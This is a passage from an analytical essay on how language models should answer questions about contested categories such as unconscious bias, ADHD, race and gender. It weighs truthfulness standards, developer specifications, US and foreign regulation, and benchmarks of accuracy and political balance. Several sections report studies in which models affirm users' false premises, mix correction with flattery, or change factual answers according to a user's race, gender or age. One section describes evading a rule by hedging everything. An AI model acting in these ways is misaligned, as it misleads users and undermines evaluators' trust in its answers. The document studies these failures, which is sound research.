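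The "classifier" half of this claim is easier to accept. Textbooks and models both spread labels, but a model can also apply one to a particular user's account of his week and adjust its description when he objects. The "classified" half depends on what counts as a response. Developers who decide to sell a model as a companion may train it to be warmer, and people may then revise their idea of what a companion is. This is a loop, but the developers make the changes, so it resembles dog breeding more than the spread of multiple personality.

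Researchers have measured parts of such loops. Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot asked people whether sets of faces looked more sad or more happy on average, and participants answered "sad" 53% of the time. A model trained on their answers gave "sad" 65% of the time, and new participants who saw its judgments became more likely to answer "sad". In another of their experiments, people who saw AI-generated pictures of financial managers, most of them white men, became more likely to pick a white man as the probable financial manager. Hiromu Yakura and colleagues analysed recordings of academic talks and found that speakers used words typical of ChatGPT, such as "delve", more often after its release.

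These studies show that a model's output can change how people judge others and how they speak. None tested whether people change because a model has classified them, or whether experts then revise the category. Looping requires both. A trial could test the first by randomly assigning people who ask about their poor concentration to different answers. One group would read that they may have ADHD, and another would read about the same difficulties without a diagnosis. Researchers could compare the groups' symptoms and behaviour a year later, using assessors who did not know which answer each person had received.

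## Which standard a model's answers should meet

Suppose an employee whose company is sending her on a diversity course asks a model, "Does unconscious bias exist?" She could be asking whether people have quick reactions to social groups, whether they are unaware of those reactions, or whether the reactions explain how her colleagues treat her. Research on the Implicit Association Test supports a different answer to each question. The model's reply should also depend on the standard its answers have to meet. The table lists five standards, with an answer that each would permit.

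| Standard | Rule | An answer it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Literal truth | State only what is true | "Yes." |
| No negligent falsehoods | State nothing that a system of the day should know is too likely to be false | "People have quick reactions that can differ from their stated views. They may or may not be aware of them." |
| Expert consensus | State what the relevant experts agree on | "Psychologists accept that people react automatically to social groups, but don't agree that the reactions are unconscious." |
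| Named framework | State what holds under a scheme, and name the scheme | "Yes, according to Greenwald and Banaji's theory." |
| Range of reasonable views | Present every view that reasonable people hold | "Some psychologists think so, others think people can notice these reactions, and some critics think the tests measure nothing new." |

### Literal truth

Read literally, "unconscious bias exists" is true if anyone has ever had a bias without knowing it. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings and chose the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left pair. When asked, nearly all of them denied that position had affected their choice. This is an unconscious bias, so "yes" is a true answer. But the employee will probably take "yes" to mean that what her course teaches about race is right,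 and a study of stockings can't show that.

Evans and colleagues distinguish narrow truthfulness, which requires a system's explicit statements to be true, from the broader requirement that the system not mislead. They suggest that the narrow rule can partly achieve the aim of the broader one, because a user can ask a follow-up question such as "Was that answer misleading?", and the model must answer that truthfully too. This helps an auditor who is looking for problems more than it helps the employee, who has no reason to suspect a plain "yes".

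### Avoiding negligent falsehoods

No system can be right about everything, so Evans and colleagues propose to penalise only negligent falsehoods. They considered penalising falsehoods that cause damage, but someone would then have to trace what happened after each statement, and people often don't realise they have been deceived. Judging negligence requires only the statement and the evidence available at the time. The standard can also become stricter as models improve. An error that was excusable in a model from 2021 may be negligent in one that can search the research literature before it answers.

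When evaluators cannot settle whether a claim is true, Evans and colleagues would penalise overconfident statements and allow suitably hedged ones. Suppose evaluators think there is a 30% chance that "people cannot detect their own racial attitudes" is false, and they accept at most a 5% chance of error in a model's flat statements. Stating the claim flatly would then be negligent, but "people may be unable to detect their own racial attitudes" would be acceptable.

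The obvious way to exploit this rule is to hedge everything. A model that replied "it's hard to say" to every question would never state a negligent falsehood, but it would be useless. It could also mislead a user who knows that it was trained on most of the published research. She will take "nobody really knows whether these tests predict behaviour" as evidence that the research is inconsistent, when many studies agree that the tests predict it only weakly.

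Evaluators can discourage this by penalising too little confidence as well as too much. One method is to have the model give a probability and set the penalty as the square of the gap between that probability and the outcome, counting true as 1 and false as 0. If the evidence supports a claim at 90%, an answer of 50% always receives a penalty of 0.25. An answer of 90% receives 0.01 if the claim is true and 0.81 if it is false, which averages 0.09, and an answer of 100% averages 0.10. The average penalty is lowest when the model reports the confidence the evidence supports.

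This method requires someone to find out eventually whether the claim was true. Someone can do that for "this test will predict who gets hired", but not for a mixed claim such as "ADHD is a disorder". So the negligence standard works well for the factual parts of a contested question, once someone has separated them from the rest.

### Expert consensus

Deferring to experts is sensible for someone who can't assess the evidence herself. The best-known danger is that experts can persist in an error. A model built to agree with American psychiatrists in 1970 would have called homosexuality a disorder, thirteen years after Evelyn Hooker's study undermined that claim.

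A defender can reply that many more dissenters turn out to be wrong than turn out to be right, as Hooker did, and that nobody in 1970 had a reliable method for telling them apart. This is a good reason to give the consensus a lot of weight, but a weaker reason to state it as fact, since the model could have said that most American psychiatrists classified homosexuality as a disorder and that the main evidence came from patients and prisoners. Both statements were true in 1970, and together they would have given the user a reason to doubt the classification.

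It can also be hard to say who the experts are. The experts on unconscious bias might be the social psychologists who use the tests or the measurement specialists who criticise them, and the two groups would give different answers. Published consensus statements don't solve this, because only people who agree sign them. The ADHD statement shows that more than a hundred specialists accept its findings, but not how many others would have refused to sign. A survey that reports how many people were asked and how many dissented is better evidence of what experts in a field think.

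### Naming a framework

If the employee has to pass a quiz at the end of her course, "according to the course materials, unconscious bias means..." is the answer she needs. Attribution suits cases like this, in which the user's purpose determines which framework applies.

Without such a purpose, attribution becomes a way to avoid answering. "According to astrology, Leos are proud" is as true as "According to DSM-5, losing things is a symptom of inattention." A model that attributes every claim never has to state which schemes deserve belief, and if it mentions only one scheme, many users will assume it endorses that scheme. Greenwald and Banaji's theory supports answering "yes" to a question about unconscious bias, but Fazio's model of attitudes would not.

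The reply is to require the model to also say how well supported the framework is. This requirement is sound, but it brings back the problem that attribution seemed to avoid. The model must then make its own claim about the evidence, and that claim has to meet some other standard.

### The range of reasonable views

In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), Taylor Sorensen and colleagues described three ways a model could reflect the variety of human opinion. An Overton-pluralistic model presents all the reasonable answers to a question in one response. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of opinions a society treats as acceptable. A steerable model answers from whichever perspective the user selects. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as people in some population would give it.

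The distributional version is useful for simulating a survey but is a bad rule for informing people. If 60% of a population believe unconscious bias exists and 40% do not, a model asked whether it exists would say "yes" to six users in ten and "no" to the other four. If the users all meant the same thing by the question, and it has an answer, the model would have given some of them a false one.

The Overton version depends on what counts as reasonable. Roughly, Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if large parts of the population would agree with it. The second condition can create false balance, because large parts of the population can be mistaken. The belief that vaccines cause autism would count as reasonable in any country where enough people held it. Sorensen and colleagues can reply that they classify conclusively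 verifiable answers separately, as correct. That protects the best-established findings, but public opinion would still count for the many claims whose evidence is good but not conclusive, including most of what psychologists know about bias.

Popularity is a better guide to which value judgments to include. Whether an employer should act on small average differences in how people react to one another is partly a question about fairness, and a model has no reason to hide that many people disagree about it. Models do not yet represent the range of people's views well. In 2025, Elinor Poole-Dayan and colleagues asked a representative sample of Americans whether models' answers represented their views. The eight models they tested covered well under half of the range on average.

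### What OpenAI and Anthropic require

Two of the largest developers publish documents that describe how their models should answer. OpenAI calls its Model Spec a "formal framework for model behavior" in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the blogger thezvi lists the rules in an early-2025 version, including "Assume an objective point of view". This is a user-level rule, so a user can override it, for instance by asking for the best case for one side.

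Under that version, the model should by default use neutral language, describe the significant views fairly, and give more attention to those with reliable support. But if the user asks for facts and not opinions, the model should answer accurately and leave out views with little support. If a question concerns something nearly everyone agrees is a grave moral wrong, such as slavery or genocide, the model should say plainly that it is wrong.

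The January 2026 version of Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, written mainly for the company's model Claude to read, sets the standard according to why people disagree. Claude should be reticent about its own opinions and offer balanced information where informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous, as on the ethics of abortion. Where the evidence is clear, as on the shape of the earth, Claude should state it plainly even if some people won't like it.

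The constitution also addresses some of the five standards. Under it, Claude should match its confidence to the evidence even when that means disagreeing with official scientific or government bodies, which rules out a strict rule of agreeing with experts. Claude may also answer within a framework without endorsing it, provided the context makes the framework clear.

Asking why people disagree is the better test for contested categories, because it separates disputes about values from disputes about evidence. But many questions about these categories involve both, so a model has to apply the test to each claim in its answer rather than to the question as a whole. When asked whether ADHD is a real disorder, for example, it should state plainly what is known about heritability but be reticent about how much impairment is too much. If it treats the whole question as a matter of values, it will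 be vague about genetics, and if it treats it all as a matter of fact, it will present a value judgment as a finding.

Publishing rules doesn't guarantee that a model will follow them either. Anthropic acknowledges that training is difficult and that Claude may not always live up to the document. Developers also have commercial reasons to appear neutral. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic publicised Claude's political even-handedness as the Trump administration stepped up its campaign against "woke AI".

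### What the US government requires of models it buys

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, in July 2025. It sets two principles for the large language models that federal agencies buy. The Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), gives agencies instructions for applying those principles.

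The first principle, truth-seeking, requires a model to be truthful when a user wants facts or analysis, to prioritise "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. This principle is close to the negligent-falsehood standard. The second, ideological neutrality, forbids developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgments into a model's outputs unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them.

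The order also names ideas that the administration objects to: "critical race theory, transgenderism, unconscious bias, intersectionality, and systemic racism" (quoted by the advocacy groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, 2026). Its definition of diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) in AI includes the "incorporation" of such concepts into a model, and DEI is its example of an ideological dogma.

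The answer to the employee's question depends on what "incorporation" covers. If it means using a concept to alter other outputs, such as changing the race of historical figures in pictures to counteract viewers' supposed biases, a model can still describe the research on unconscious bias. If it also covers saying that some form of unconscious bias exists, the order conflicts with its own first principle, because in some senses the claim is true. The first reading fits the order as a whole better. But a company that could lose a contract has a reason to train its model to avoid the concept altogether.

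The Office of Management and Budget eased this problem a little by restating the neutrality principle without mentioning DEI or the listed concepts. Its memorandum mostly covers paperwork. Agencies must ask a vendor for its acceptable-use policy, a summary of how the developer trained and tested the model, guidance for users, and a channel for reporting outputs that break the principles. They may also ask for other information, such as any instructions on what the model should do when reliable information is "subject to individual interpretation", and any changes the vendor made to comply with the laws of a government other than the federal one, which would include American states.

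Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procurement policies, and the memorandum expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it. An agency can end a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. The memorandum contains no method for deciding whether an answer is true or neutral, so an official who receives a complaint about a model's answer on unconscious bias has to judge it without one.

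### The FTC's proposal for everyone else

The Federal Trade Commission's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would extend federal oversight to models that companies sell to the public. The commission enforces a law against deceptive business practices. In December 2025, a second executive order directed it to explain how that law applies when states require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models, and it issued the proposal in response in July 2026.

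Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains the reasoning. AI companies have led people to believe, explicitly or implicitly, that their systems try to give users what they ask for. Someone who asks a factual question therefore expects the system to try to answer truthfully. If the company has secretly trained it to pursue another objective, the company has deceived that person. The FTC excludes hallucinations, the false statements models make because of technical limits. A company can also avoid liability by disclosing its objectives prominently and persistently. A line buried in the terms of service may not be enough.

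On this theory, a company's liability depends largely on what it led its users to expect. A company that openly sold a chatbot with a political slant could give one-sided answers about unconscious bias without deceiving anyone, but one that promised objectivity and secretly trained its model to say "yes" could be liable even though "yes" is true in some senses. The theory has some merit, since secretly slanting answers is deceptive whichever way they slant. *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), a comment from the think tank Foundation for Defense of Democracies, argues that the integrity of AI systems becomes a consumer protection issue as people come to rely on them for information.

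The theory is hard to apply because, to show that a company distorted an answer, the FTC needs an undistorted answer to compare it with. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation argue that no undistorted version of a model exists. After its first stage of training, a model only continues text, and developers make it useful by choosing which answers to reward. ZwillGen's *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026) gives the example of training a model not to flatter its users, which could be described as either steering the model or preventing inaccuracy. The FTC would also have to choose how to interpret ambiguous questions such as "Is race biological?"

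Other objections concern discrimination. *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law* (Rozen and Godoy, 2026) reports the FTC's view that companies may break the law by training chatbots to avoid responses that discriminate against particular groups. The FTC's main example is a Colorado law on discrimination by AI systems, and the agency argues that complying with a state law is no defence for an undisclosed distortion. The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* replies that it is false to assume that correcting a bias makes a system less accurate. In a comment for The Digital Chamber, an industry group, Beaudet gives the example of facial recognition, which needs extra training to work equally well on black and white faces.

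That example is convincing because everyone agrees on what a correct match is, but it doesn't apply to every case. If a developer trained a model to deny a real average difference between two groups because the difference was unwelcome, the model would be less accurate, and the FTC would have a point. Whether reducing bias makes a system more or less truthful depends on what the system originally got wrong.

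Both FTC commissioners voted to seek comments, which the FTC (2026) accepted until 31 July. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026) and eight other organisations asked it to withdraw the proposal. At the end of August, the Federal Register, the government's official journal, still listed the policy statement as proposed. The law firm BCLP (2026) points out that a policy statement is normally an agency's least binding form of guidance, so even a final version would have limited legal force. Companies may still follow it to avoid an investigation.

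### The danger of an official arbiter

Evans and colleagues wanted institutions to judge AI systems' statements. They imagined adjudication bodies that would rule on challenged claims and certification bodies that would assess whole systems. They warned that a government could take control of such an institution and use it for propaganda or censorship, or that the institution could adopt a mistaken view in good faith and make it hard to correct. To reduce these risks, they suggested that adjudicators should penalise only egregious untruths, avoid binding themselves strongly to past rulings, and leave models free to propose unconventional theories.

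An arbiter is most dangerous when it rules on contested categories, because its errors there are hard to demonstrate. Anyone with a thermometer could refute a ruling that water boils at 50°C. But an arbiter that ruled in 1970 that homosexuality was a disorder could have cited the DSM, and a developer whose model gave weight to Hooker's contrary results would have been in breach of the ruling.

The three advocacy groups make a similar argument against the FTC's proposal. They imagine an agency telling newspapers that readers expect the truth, and that any paper with an undisclosed ideological aim must change its editing or carry a permanent disclaimer. They add that a future commission could apply the same power to what models say about climate science or vaccines. Free Press (2026), another advocacy group, says that the FTC "is not equipped to determine the truth of these outputs".

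The FTC would probably reply, as Arnold & Porter expect, that it is policing misleading commercial claims, not editorial judgments. The proposal weakens this reply with examples such as a developer who corrects for "historical injustices" and a company that pursues "so-called 'equity'". The same rule would apply to a developer who secretly trained a model to play down slavery, but the examples suggest which cases the FTC has in mind.

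Without an official arbiter, the decision stays with a few companies, which already choose what their models tell hundreds of millions of people about race and gender and which voters can't remove. The advocacy groups answer that the US Constitution's guarantee of free speech restrains governments and protects private speakers, and that competition law is the proper way to deal with concentrated power. Users who distrust one company's model can also try another, whereas a government rule can change all the models at once. Since either can be wrong, this is a reason to prefer standards set by many developers to a single government standard. It also gives developers a strong reason to publish their standards, since users can't choose between standards they don't know about.

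### Rules outside the United States

China regulates both accuracy and ideology. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services to uphold "core socialist values", prevent discrimination on grounds such as ethnicity and gender, and take effective steps to make outputs more accurate and reliable. An earlier draft required generated content to be true and accurate. Regulators dropped this absolute requirement, which no model could have met, but kept the ideological one. American policy forbids ideological judgments that users can't see, while Chinese policy requires a particular set of values. Both governments, though, have linked accuracy to their own views of which ideas distort the truth.

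The European Union has no general rule that AI models must tell the truth, but its General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and correct it on request. The privacy group noyb has used this rule to bring complaints against OpenAI over false statements that ChatGPT made about individuals.

In March 2025 the EU's Court of Justice applied the accuracy rule to a contested category. Hungary's asylum register recorded an Iranian trans man with refugee status as female, and the authorities refused to change the entry without proof of surgery. The court held that the accuracy of the entry depends on the purpose for which the authority collected it. If the purpose was to identify him, the relevant fact appeared to be the gender he lived in, not the one he was assigned at birth. Although the case concerned a register rather than a model, it shows how a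 legal duty of accuracy can work without an official definition of "man". Jennifer Saul's account of "woman" is similar, in that the word's correct use depends on what matters in the context. This approach is harder to apply to a chatbot, because users often don't state the purpose of their questions, whereas a register's purpose is stated.

### Whether one answer can be both truthful and neutral

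A model can be neutral in its aims, its effects or its vocabulary. Neutral aims are compatible with truthfulness, because a developer can train a model to follow the evidence regardless of which side benefits. The American neutrality principle seems to require little more than this, since it concerns what developers "intentionally encode".

A truthful answer will favour one side when the evidence does, so a model's answers often can't be neutral in their effects. Telling the employee that the race IAT is little help in predicting how any one person will behave helps critics of her course, while telling her about the experiment on science professors' salary offers helps its supporters. A model could avoid helping either side only by leaving out something true and relevant.

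A model can't settle value judgments by reporting evidence, but it can state them as conditions. For example, it can say "If a disorder requires a failure of some evolved mechanism, nobody has shown that ADHD is one" without taking a position on what a disorder requires. However, the user may have wanted a verdict, and a reply made up entirely of conditions is as tiring as one made up of caveats. One or two conditions are usually enough, since most people who ask care about a particular consequence, such as whether a child should take medication.

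Neutral vocabulary is the hardest standard to meet. The constitution and the Model Spec both call for neutral terms, but a contested category may not have any. A model that writes a paragraph about Anna has to call her "she", "he" or "they", or conspicuously repeat her name, and many people on one side or the other will object to each choice. A model can follow the usage of the user or of the person it is describing, and can explain its choice if the user asks. Either policy can be consistent and open, but neither is neutral between Anna's colleagues. The phrase "unconscious bias" is a smaller example of the same problem. Using "unconscious" takes one side in a dispute among psychologists, and "bias" suggests a fault to people who don't know its statistical meaning.

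## How existing tests score such claims

OpenAI and Anthropic can publish rules for how their models should answer, but checking whether the models follow them requires scoring actual answers. Most truthfulness tests are meant for questions with undisputed answers, such as when a treaty was signed. Tests of political balance cover disputed topics, including gender roles, but don't check whether an answer is true.

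### Questions with one right answer

In 2021 Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans released TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to elicit popular falsehoods, such as what happens if you eat watermelon seeds. Each question has true and false reference answers, and the standard is literal truth about the real world. A claim that holds only within a belief system or tradition counts as false, so an answer that presents astrology as fact fails. The best model in the original study, a version of GPT-3, was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a human.

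Literal truth is a good standard for a question about watermelon seeds because everyone understands the question the same way. It is less useful for "Was Asperger's abolished?" because that question has more than one reading, and the standard doesn't determine which reading to use.

TruthfulQA counts an answer as truthful if it contains no false claims, so "I have no comment" qualifies. It therefore scores informativeness separately. Only 21% of GPT-3's answers were both truthful and informative.

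TruthfulQA is now mainly of historical interest. In January 2025 Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja showed that someone could use a few simple rules to pick the right option about 80% of the time, without reading the question, in its multiple-choice version. Its designers then released a new version with two options per question.

OpenAI's SimpleQA, from 2024, leaves out disputed questions. Each of its 4,326 short questions had to have a single, indisputable answer that would not change over time, and two people had to arrive at that answer independently. A grader marks each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. GPT-4o got 38% right. SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned-up set of 1,000 questions that researchers at Google published in 2025, still asks for short, settled facts.

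Such a test could include "In what year did the American Psychiatric Association publish DSM-5?" but not "Is ADHD real?" This restriction is sensible for a test of recall, but it means that a high "factuality" score on such a test is no evidence of how well a model handles contested categories.

Adding contested questions with fixed answers would create a different problem, because a benchmark's labels can become an accepted standard. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) gives the example of RealToxicityPrompts, which uses an automated tool to rate how toxic a text is. Researchers widely adopted the tool's ratings as the measure of toxicity despite its known biases.

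### Checking an answer claim by claim

A user who asks whether ADHD is real usually gets several paragraphs, which can't be matched against a one-line answer key. In 2023 Sewon Min and colleagues published FActScore, a method for scoring long answers. It splits an answer into short claims, retrieves passages about each one from a chosen source, and uses a model to judge whether the passages support the claim. FActScore checked biographies against Wikipedia. VeriScore, a later method, uses web searches and also rewards an answer for making enough supported claims.

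VeriScore combines two quantities. Precision is the share of an answer's claims that the evidence supports. Recall is the number of supported claims divided by K, the median number of claims per answer, with a maximum of 1. The score is

2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If K is 19, an answer with 9 supported claims out of 12 has a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.47, so it scores 0.58. An answer with 15 supported claims out of 20 has the same precision but scores 0.77. A long list of safe facts about ADHD could therefore score higher than a short answer that explained exactly what people disagree about.

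A more basic difficulty is deciding which claims anyone can check. In *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?*, Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues (2026) had 18 models write 200-word paragraphs on 2,500 topics in five fields, and scored them with methods of this kind. To check how reliable the scores were, they gave 958 of the models' claims to human annotators, two for each field, all with at least a bachelor's degree in it. The annotators first decided whether each claim was scientifically "check-worthy" and, if it was, whether the reference documents supported it.

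The annotators agreed on whether a claim was worth checking 77% of the time, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.29. In the social and behavioural sciences, which cover most contested categories, they agreed 72% of the time, with a kappa of 0.24. The two annotators in that field both accepted 116 of the 187 claims and split on about 52. Since each accepted roughly three-quarters of the claims, they would have agreed about 63% of the time by chance.

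Many of the disagreements were about meaning. One annotator took "conflict" to include any social tension, and so accepted "Climate-induced migration can create fertile ground for conflict", while the other thought the claim too vague to verify. Yet both accepted "Social media platforms influence democratic processes", which is hardly more specific. "ADHD is a real disorder" would probably also divide annotators, and the model's score would depend on which annotator checked the claim.

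Annotators also disagreed about whether the evidence supported claims that both considered checkable, with a kappa of 0.30 overall and 0.19 in the social and behavioural sciences. VeriScore's verdicts agreed with the human ones at a kappa of 0.27, compared with 0.05 for a version of FActScore that used a survey article on each topic as its source. This comparison favours VeriScore because the annotators worked mainly from the search results it had retrieved. The figures for single fields are rough because each field had only two annotators, but they are low enough that a difference of a few points between two models' scores on social science means little.

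Splitting can also lower the score of a careful answer. Suppose a model writes, "If races must have sharp genetic boundaries, there are no races, but if ancestry from one region is enough, there are." A program that drops the conditions will extract "There are no races" and "There are races". At most one of these can be true, so the model loses marks for a correct sentence. To avoid this, the program has to keep each condition with its claim, and the checker has to look for evidence about the whole conditional.

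Scores also depend on the source used to check a claim. Abu Ahmad and colleagues found that scores based on the survey articles and scores based on web searches correlated at only 0.22, and that the web searches sometimes returned social media posts. A training company's website and a critic's review would support opposite verdicts on the claim "The IAT measures unconscious bias".

### Tests of political balance

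Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test that gives a model the same kind of task from two opposing political perspectives, for example an essay in favour of a policy and another against it. The test has 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, mainly from American politics. Claude Sonnet 4.5 grades whether the model treated both requests with similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. It also records whether the responses acknowledge opposing views and whether the model refused.

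Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports similar results for two later models, 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A model can score this high and still treat one side unfairly in every pair on a topic such as transgender athletes. Topics have nine pairs on average, so that failure would lower the overall score by less than one percentage point.

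The choice of grader made only a modest difference. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same verdict on even-handedness for 92% of the pairs, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed on 85%. But graders who agree can share a mistake, as ChatGPT and the human raters of speed dates did. The two models also sometimes applied even-handedness differently. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one response sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

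OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses single questions. It has about 500 of them, five on each of 100 topics, and they range from emotionally charged liberal wording to emotionally charged conservative wording. The topics include gender roles and parenting. GPT-5 thinking grades each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased, and looks for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint in political terms
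- amplifying the user's slant
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side when several are legitimate
- refusing to answer without a valid reason

OpenAI's older models scored 0.138 (o3) and 0.107 (GPT-4o) at worst, and its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Charged questions produced more bias than neutral ones, and charged liberal questions produced more than charged conservative ones. OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses in ordinary use show any sign of political bias. That figure is low partly because few users ask politically slanted questions, so it doesn't measure the risk for someone who does.

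Neither company's score measures truth. Suppose one user asks what research shows that humans fall into sharply separate races, and another asks what research shows that they do not. A truthful model has much better evidence to offer the second user. Anthropic's grader checks whether the evidence in both responses is similarly strong, so it could mark the model down for being accurate. Anthropic lists factual accuracy among its aims for Claude, but this test doesn't score it. Equal treatment is easier to defend when users ask for persuasive essays, because a model that writes one on request is not asserting its conclusion. But Anthropic's test also includes requests like "what research backs up…", and users expect factual answers to those.

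OpenAI's test avoids part of this problem by penalising one-sided coverage only where several legitimate viewpoints exist. But the grader must then decide which viewpoints are legitimate, and that decision determines which answers lose marks, as an answer key would. The rule against dismissing users is also hard to apply to disputed vocabulary. OpenAI gives putting a user's phrase in scare quotes as an example of dismissal, but a model that puts "unconscious bias" in quotation marks may be either dismissing the user or mentioning the term without endorsing the theory behind it.

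In another kind of test, people judge whether an answer includes their view. Poole-Dayan and colleagues had 1,209 Americans rate models' answers to 60 questions. They grouped the participants by viewpoint and counted a viewpoint as covered if its holders felt, on average, that the answer represented them. The models scored between 0.35 and 0.41, where 1 would mean that every group felt represented. Like the Overton standard, this measure suits questions about values better than questions of fact.

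### What models say about contested categories

Models often recognise a psychological myth when asked about it directly, but accept it when a user takes it for granted. In 2025, Eileen Richter and colleagues tested ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek on common myths about the brain and learning. The models judged about 80% of the statements correctly, more than experienced teachers had. But when the researchers asked for material to help "visual learners", the models supplied it without questioning the idea. They were much more likely to object when the researchers also told them to correct unsupported assumptions.

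*Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) examined the same weakness in seven models and five languages, using false statements drawn from exam questions in many subjects. The researchers asked the models either to verify a statement or to recommend reading about it, as a student or a professor might. When asked for reading, the models pushed back in 65.3% of their answers. They mixed pushback with praise or confirmation in 29.4% of all answers to reading requests, so about 45% of the answers that corrected the user also affirmed the error in some way. Gemini 2.5 Pro mixed the two in 60.1% of its answers.

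A test that gives each answer a single label would count most of these mixed responses as corrections, but users may not read them that way. In an experiment with 300 people, some answers that contained pushback came across as neutral or as agreeing with the false statement.

The statements in this study were plainly false, so any confirmation was an error, but for a contested category a mixed answer may be right. If a user says that ADHD is a social construct and asks for reading suggestions, an accurate reply would confirm that people chose the diagnostic threshold and deny that the difficulties are imaginary. A grader would have to check which claim each phrase affirms or corrects, because counting affirming and correcting phrases would not distinguish this reply from an evasive one.

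In 2025, Ayoub Bouguettaya and colleagues tested four models on ten psychiatric cases, in versions that stated the patient's race, implied it or left it out. The diagnoses changed little between versions, but the treatment advice often changed. In the ADHD case, two models recommended medication when the text didn't mention race but not when it stated the patient's race. Ten cases are too few for a reliable error rate. The study also took the diagnostic categories as given, so it doesn't show whether models accurately explain how valid those categories are.

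Claims about race in medicine are easier to score because medical bodies have withdrawn some of them. In 2023, Jesutofunmi Omiye and colleagues asked four chatbots nine questions, five times each, and checked the answers for discredited beliefs about racial differences. All four chatbots produced some. Some recommended adjusting a measure of kidney function for race, which American kidney specialists had advised against in 2021. "The older formula includes an adjustment for race" is still true as a framework-relative claim, so a grader has to check whether the model was describing the formula or recommending it. These chatbots are several generations old, so their errors can't be used to estimate what current models do.

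For gender, researchers have measured models' associations as well as their explicit answers. Franziska Sofia Hafner and colleagues reported in 2025 that 16 language models tied gender words closely to biological sex, and that larger models did so more strongly. They also found that the models associated terms such as "nonbinary" with illness, which is evidence of a harmful stereotype. Whether the link to biological sex is an error depends on which account of "woman" is right, since Byrne would expect a model that had learned English well to make that link.

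A model can also associate social groups with stereotypes that it doesn't assert. In 2025, Xuechunzi Bai and colleagues adapted the Implicit Association Test for models by asking them to pair words with social groups. Eight models that appeared unbiased on explicit questions still produced widespread stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. This result is evidence that a model's answers could be biased when it writes a story or screens a job application, though researchers would have to test those tasks separately. It isn't evidence that the answers are untruthful, because a model that pairs "woman" with "home" hasn't stated a falsehood about women.

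### Answers that depend on who is asking

A model can also give different users different answers to the same question. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025) added the same set of questions to the end of 8,011 real conversations between chatbots and 1,396 people who had reported their age, gender and ethnicity. The questions called for a yes, a no or a salary figure, and the right answer did not depend on who was asking. One asked whether climate change is making extreme weather more frequent and intense.

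Llama 3 and Qwen3 both gave different answers depending on the user's identity. In some subject areas, over half the questions drew significantly different responses for Black and white users, or for women and men. On politically charged factual questions, both models gave more liberal answers to women than to men and more conservative answers to Black users than to white users. Older users also got more conservative answers than younger ones.

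These results show that the effect exists, but they can make it look larger than it is. With about 8,000 conversations behind each question, even a tiny shift can be statistically significant. In the salary questions, the largest average gap was just over $400. Kearney and colleagues also chose the medical and legal questions on which the models were least certain, where a small nudge is most likely to change the answer. Some users may also have stated their identity or politics in the earlier conversation, so the models may have reacted to those statements rather than to how people write.

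Experiments on dialect address that last doubt by changing only the wording. In 2024 Valentin Hofmann and colleagues showed models text in African American English and in standardised American English. The models were more likely to assign speakers of African American English less prestigious jobs, and to recommend convicting them or sentencing them to death in imaginary trials. But Kearney and colleagues cite another study that found no significant difference between the two dialects in which universities and places to live models recommended.

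*ConsistencyAI* (Banyas, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) told models explicitly who was asking. The researchers asked 25 models for five facts on each of 15 topics, on behalf of 100 invented American personas, and used software to measure how similar the answers were in meaning. Average similarity ranged from 0.67 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.91 for Grok 4. Because a model's answers can vary even when the prompt stays the same, the researchers also repeated one question 100 times for one persona. For 20 of the 25 models, answers to different personas varied more than answers to the same persona. When the researchers compared only the names of people and organisations in the answers, this was true of 14 models. The repeated trials covered only one topic, which weakens the comparison.

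As in a psychological test, consistency does not prove truth, and some differences between answers are not faults. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave simpler explanations to children. Users with different purposes may also need different readings of a word such as "woman". To distinguish useful adaptation from bias, a tester would have to check whether each answer is true under the reading it uses, and whether that reading was chosen because of the user's purpose rather than just their age or race.

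### Whether the tests measure what they name

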